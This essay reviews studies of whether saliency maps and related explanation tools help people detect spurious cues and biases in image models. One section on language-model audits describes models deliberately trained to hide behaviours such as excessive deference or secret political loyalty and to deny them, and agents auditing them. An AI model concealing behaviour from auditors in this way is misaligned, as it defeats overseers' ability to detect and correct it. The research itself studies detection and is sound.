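A border is easy to isolate in a set of example images, but Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested a cue that was part of a complete scene. They showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. Five other images illustrated the features behind each decision. If all five had the same background as the original, this implied that the AI was using the background. An introductory video warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would not work on other images.

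The warning had little effect. Participants rated the AI an average of 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which was not a significant difference. Only five people rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, while 14 showed the opposite preference. People did care about relevant features, rating the AI about 12 points higher when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same. Participants may have missed the repeated backgrounds, or seen nothing wrong with them. Either way, showing people what a model uses doesn't ensure that they will recognize it as irrelevant.

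### Replacing the human search

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that automates the work of thinking up possible cues and testing them. The agent proposes an attribute that an image model might rely on, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, and checks the model's scores. After reaching a conclusion, it generates new pictures of the same object with and without the attribute. If the scores don't differ enough, it revises the conclusion and starts again. In one example, the agent first concluded that a model recognized teddy bears in educational settings, but its own test showed that pictures of children interacting with the bears scored highest.

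To evaluate the agent, the researchers built 130 artificial models with 18 types of reliance. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when a chosen attribute was missing. One gave birds a high score only when they were on a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of three comparison methods without self-reflection, and they generally improved from round to round. For models with strong reliance, a language model judged the agent's description closer to the truth in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

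Some improvement between rounds is to be expected, because the agent checks its conclusions in much the same way as the benchmark scores them. But one comparison method used that same score to choose the best of ten independent attempts and still did worse, so revising a conclusion seems to help more than trying again.

The agent found both attributes in four of the five models that relied on two attributes together, but in only one of the five that responded to either attribute alone, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An auditor who fixed only that bias could wrongly assume that the model was sound. Because all 130 models were built with a bias, the benchmark doesn't show how often the agent would report a bias in an unbiased model.

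The agent also found apparent biases that nobody had planted. YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, gave pedestrians higher scores when the picture included a crosswalk. This kind of search could help a blinded auditor more than a saliency map, because the agent suggests the cue and then tests its effect. But it depends on generating suitable pictures, and Li and colleagues warn that it may be less reliable for rare concepts.

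Concept extraction can also be part of an automated search for bias. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that factorizes activations and looks for the concept behind a bias without bias labels. In a biased bird classifier, the method consistently recovered a concept dominated by the background. In tests with colored digits, it did not find spurious concepts in unbiased models. Neither result required a person to recognize the cue, but someone still has to decide whether the model should use it.

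### Audits of language models

Researchers have begun to test interpretability tools for language models in a similar way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a common method, the auditing game, in which researchers train a model to hide some behavior and measure how much a tool helps an auditor find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 using a model with a hidden objective.

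In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as auditors. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

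With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used another language model to write many varied text fragments, had the audited model continue them, and gave the agent all the results. As with the grid of sorted images, a large set of inputs and outputs was difficult to outperform.

Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that were trained on documents describing the hidden behavior and given the weaker form of training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned the behavior from example conversations. One tool, meant to steer the model toward honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

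Some tools produced useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately but did not help the agent. They found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. People face the last two problems with saliency maps as well. But an agent's difficulties may not match a person's, and a more capable agent might use the same tools better. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so this benchmark also does not measure false alarms. *Would this change your answer?* notes that it is also unclear whether tools that find planted behaviors would find ones that arise naturally.

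Two 2026 studies tested language-model tools with people, but neither measured whether people with the tool catch hidden behaviors that people without it miss. *PatchLens* compares how well novices understand text generation after using one of two interactive tools. The user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* relied on subjective ratings after short sessions.

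## What 68 studies show together and how explanations should be tested

Experiments on saliency maps used different images, models, participants and questions, so when their results conflict, it is hard to tell which of these differences is the cause. Müller, an engineering psychology researcher at TU Dresden, looked for patterns across the literature and, in a February 2024 search, found 68 studies in 52 publications.

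To qualify, a study had to use a real attribution method on a real deep network that classified images or did a related task, such as answering questions about a picture. It also had to measure how well people performed a task and compare the maps with an alternative, such as no explanation or another kind of explanation. Müller left out studies that only asked people how much they trusted or liked the maps, but set no minimum standard of quality. Only 36 of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 62% of the studies tested laypeople, and 9% tested experts in the subject of the images.

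### Benefits, null results and costs

Forty-seven of the studies compared saliency maps with no explanation. Müller recorded whether each of these found a benefit, no effect or a cost.

| Outcome | Share of the 47 studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 55.3% | 26 |
| No effect | 70.2% | 33 |
| Cost | 29.8% | 14 |

The shares add up to 155% because one study can count in all three rows. A study of diabetic eye disease counted in all three because the maps made doctors more accurate when the disease was present and less accurate when it was absent, but had no overall effect on accuracy.

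For this reason, 55.3% isn't the chance that a saliency map will help someone. A study that finds a benefit for one kind of image counts as much as a study that finds a benefit throughout. Studies that make many comparisons are also more likely to find a benefit by chance. If a study tests five useless maps independently at the usual 5% level, it has about a 12% chance of finding at least one significant benefit. The "no effect" row is also hard to interpret, since many small experiments would miss a modest effect. Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages and doesn't try to combine the results into one figure.

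Saliency maps look worse when compared with other kinds of explanation. They did less well than extended maps or different explanations in 76% of the 25 studies that made this comparison. But researchers often design such studies to promote a new method. About half of the publications were papers about a technical innovation, with a user study added.

### The task and the attribution method

Müller concludes that a map's usefulness depends more on the task than on the attribution method that produced it. Maps helped when knowing where to look was most of the task. For example, they worked well in teaching, where people learned to distinguish similar butterflies or Chinese characters and later did better on a test. When people only had to classify images, Müller found no convincing benefit. The positive results came mostly from comparisons with random guessing or randomly chosen pieces of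 the image, which are easy to beat.

Within individual studies, by contrast, the type of explanation changed the results more often than any other factor did, in 53% of them. However, 79% of the studies varied the type of explanation, while very few gave people more than one task, so few could have shown an effect of the task. Müller therefore had to compare tasks across studies, which also differed in their images, models and participants.

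Classifying tasks is also partly a matter of judgment. Müller counts a task as image-focused if people decide whether a word matches part of an image, but as AI-focused if they decide whether to accept a model's label for an image. Müller acknowledges that the two tasks have the same structure.

The attribution method still matters for tasks that location information can help solve, because a poor method can make the maps less helpful. On huskies, for instance, Grad-CAM helped people much more than the plain gradient did. A better method may not help with tasks that location can't solve.

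### How strong is the evidence on bias detection?

Müller finds the most consistent evidence of benefit in studies where people had to identify a bug or a bias, and calls saliency maps a valuable tool for this. The review's appendix lists ten such studies and records a benefit in eight. The table below covers the seven experiments whose designs appeared in earlier comparisons of maps. It omits the other three, which studied practitioners.

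| Experiment | Müller's coding | Separate group without explanations | Control map | Sound model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, huskies | Benefit | No | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues, captions | Cost and no effect | No | No | Yes |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Benefit and no effect | No | No | Yes |
| Colin and colleagues, huskies | Benefit and no effect | Yes | Yes | No |
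| Fel and colleagues, huskies | Benefit | Reused from Colin and colleagues | Reused | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Benefit and no effect | Yes | No | Yes |
| Achtibat and colleagues, black border | Not coded | No | No | Yes |

The eight benefits are weaker evidence than they appear. The map results from Colin and colleagues and from Fel and colleagues come from the same participants, so the table contains only two independent experiments with a separate comparison group. One tested only a biased model. In the other, maps moved the typical deployment rating from favorable to undecided.

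Müller also cites both deployment studies as evidence that saliency maps make people more likely to recommend a sound model. The 2020 study had no baseline condition, so it can't establish this. In the 2022 study, maps were associated with a higher median rating of the sound model only among participants the researchers had warned about spurious cues.

The appendix doesn't include the randomized experiment, which did not show that heatmaps protected clinicians from biased predictions. The clinicians had to diagnose patients rather than inspect a model, so the result limits how far Müller's verdict applies but doesn't contradict it.

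The verdict is best supported when the cue is large, visible and away from the object. Müller similarly concludes in the review that maps are useful for understanding a model's errors only if the causes are tied to a location. The review does not separate blinded participants from those who knew which cue to look for, as in the border experiment.

### Practitioners looking for bugs

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied people who build models for a living, rather than online workers who spend a few minutes with a model and never see it again. They first interviewed 18 practitioners about how they look for faults. The practitioners typically formed a hypothesis from one image and then checked it on others. For instance, if a model recognized a gila woodpecker photographed on a cactus, they might suspect that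 it was using the cactus. Some wanted a summary of how often the model relied on such a feature, and some wanted to know what it would predict without the cactus.

The researchers built an interface with these functions and watched 18 practitioners use it to examine a bird classifier. Two thirds of them identified bugs. They combined saliency maps with text and with summaries across many images, and followed no standard order. Since the interface offered all these explanations together, the success rate can't show how much the maps contributed.

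Some practitioners also identified the wrong bug. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. In Müller's summary of the study, practitioners sometimes stopped looking once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. They also tended to assume that the features behind correct predictions were relevant and those behind incorrect predictions were irrelevant. In a biased model, the spurious cue produces the right answer on most images, so a practitioner who reasons this way would wrongly judge a cue such as the cactus to be relevant.

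Two further studies in Müller's appendix concern professional developers who used saliency maps in their work. The developers found the maps helpful for spotting unreasonable attention and forming hypotheses, but they couldn't always tell whether a problem affected the whole dataset or what to do about it.

Most experiments can't show whether people tend to stop searching after they find one cue. If a model has only one planted cue, someone who finds it and stops still gets a perfect score. A test could plant two cues in some models and count how many people find both.

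### Measuring performance instead of trust

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, examined whether the choice of question changes which explanation looks better. People saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized.

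In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made their own decisions about the fat content, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with one kind of explanation in one half of the session and the other kind in the other half.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
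| **Making a decision with the AI** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when they saw similar meals, while people who made their own decisions trusted it more when they saw ingredients. But with ingredients, the second group was 15 percentage points worse at overcoming the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01), so a researcher who relied on that group's trust would have chosen the explanation that left more mistakes uncorrected. Prediction accuracy would not have helped the researcher choose, because it showed no difference between the two explanations.

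Buçinca and colleagues suggest that attention explains the contrast. People asked to predict an AI's answer must study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Their finding that explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74% is less certain than the p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the analysis treated about 2,000 answers from only 84 people as independent.

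They also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding. Eight preferred the similar meals, like most people in the prediction experiment and unlike most people who had decided in silence. Talking through each decision probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Sessions in which practitioners describe their reasoning may therefore overstate how carefully people use explanations at work.

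Forward simulation still has some value for studying bias. An auditor's job is to examine the model, so predicting its behavior is closer to the auditor's real work than it was to the task of someone judging a meal. Müller kept such tasks in the review for similar reasons. But an auditor must also decide whether to approve the model, so a sound test should measure both whether participants can identify the cue and whether they reject the model because of it.

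### Three evaluations that disagree

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared stated trust, measured ability and computed scores in a single experiment. Its 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME, depending on their group. For each of 12 kinds of object, they studied three images with maps, estimated how often the network would classify that kind of object correctly, and then judged which of six new images it would get right.

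The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction or in their trust in the maps or the network, but their abilities did differ. Grad-CAM users' estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backprop users and 21.3 for LIME users. Grad-CAM users also misjudged 37% of the new images, compared with 40% for LIME users, a difference of about two images out of 72.

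Guided Backprop scored best on four of the seven computed measures, even though its maps depend little on what a network has learned.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates when a map's score was better. Of 21 combinations of map and measure, 12 showed a significant relationship, but in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. The experiment had only 12 kinds of object, so a few that were unusually hard to judge could have produced several of these relationships. The results add to the evidence that faithfulness scores are weakly linked to usefulness, but they don't show why.

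Computed scores even disagree with one another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* benchmarks 17 explanation methods with 20 measures and finds a high risk that conflicts between measures will make rankings unreliable. A developer could make any of several methods look best by choosing a measure that favors it.

The experiment by Kares and colleagues had no group that worked without saliency maps, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM helped people judge the network or only confused them less than the other maps did.

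### Groups without explanations and with control maps

A group that sees no explanation is a better baseline than random guessing. In Shen and Huang's second experiment, people with maps identified the wrong label a network had predicted far more often than chance, but people without maps did even better.

A test also needs a group that sees a control map, because a map from an attribution method may contain little information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. If such a map highlights a conspicuous tag for both a biased model and an unbiased one, participants may conclude that both are biased.

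Researchers should also give the comparison group a useful alternative, such as a grid of images sorted by the model's output, which is easy to make and can be hard to outperform.

### Sound models and false alarms

An experiment that tests only biased models can't show whether explanations improve people's judgment or only make them more suspicious. The experiment also needs to have people decide whether to reject a sound model.

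| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the biased model | 20% | 50% |
| Rejected the sound model (false alarms) | 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.44 | 0.25 |

If the researchers had tested only the biased model, they would have reported that maps more than doubled the detection rate. But the maps increased false alarms by the same 30 points. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates these effects with a measure called sensitivity:

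$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of people who reject the biased model, and $F$ is the share who reject the sound one. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, where 50% is 0 and smaller shares are negative. A $d'$ of 0 would mean that people couldn't tell the models apart. Here, $d'$ is −0.84 − (−1.28) = 0.44 without maps and 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 with them.

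The calculation assumes that people's suspicion of each model follows a bell curve with the same spread, and that they reject a model when their suspicion passes some threshold. In this example, maps lowered the threshold and made the two models harder to tell apart. If people without maps had lowered their threshold enough to reject the sound model 40% of the time, then at their sensitivity of 0.44 they would have rejected the biased one about 57% of the time. A general warning to be stricter could have worked better than the maps.

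A hospital might still accept many false alarms to avoid one dangerous model. The number of false alarms for each additional biased model caught depends on how common biased models are. If 100 models in 1,000 are biased, the maps would lead people to reject 30 more biased models and 270 more sound ones, or nine sound models for each additional biased one.

The same calculation, applied to the percentages Achtibat and colleagues published for their border experiment, gives a sensitivity of about 1.8 for the concept-based method CRP, 0.7 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM users detected the border's influence to some extent, but less well than one would conclude from their success rate on the biased model alone.

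Measuring a change in sensitivity takes far more data than measuring a change in one rejection rate. Each group would have to make about 900 independent judgments of each model for the difference between 0.44 and 0.25 to reach statistical significance. Experiments with 30 people per group can detect only very large improvements.

### Blinded participants and cues of graded difficulty

Instructions should not reveal what participants are supposed to find. Even a general warning about hidden cues may have changed people's ratings in the 2022 deployment study. Questions can also reveal the answer. Researchers can avoid this by not mentioning any particular cue until participants have made a decision and described the model's reasoning in their own words.

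It also helps to know exactly what each model is doing. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of models with verified bugs, which researchers would create by adding artificial cues to existing datasets. Different teams could then test their explanations on the same models. The proposal also raises the question of how quickly people find a bug, which depends heavily on the images they see. If an experimenter shows ten images that all contain the cue, participants don't have to find those images themselves, which is much of an auditor's work.

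Such a collection would be most useful if the cues ranged from easy to hard in small steps. The husky, leaf and fox tasks differed in too many ways to show which property of a cue makes it hard for people to detect. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in testing faithfulness by changing only how well the heatmap overlapped the right part of a graph. Researchers could vary spurious cues in the same way, for example by shrinking a hospital tag, moving it onto the bone, or training models that follow it 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. They would also need to report people's ratings for each version separately, which the 2022 deployment study did not do for its three cues.
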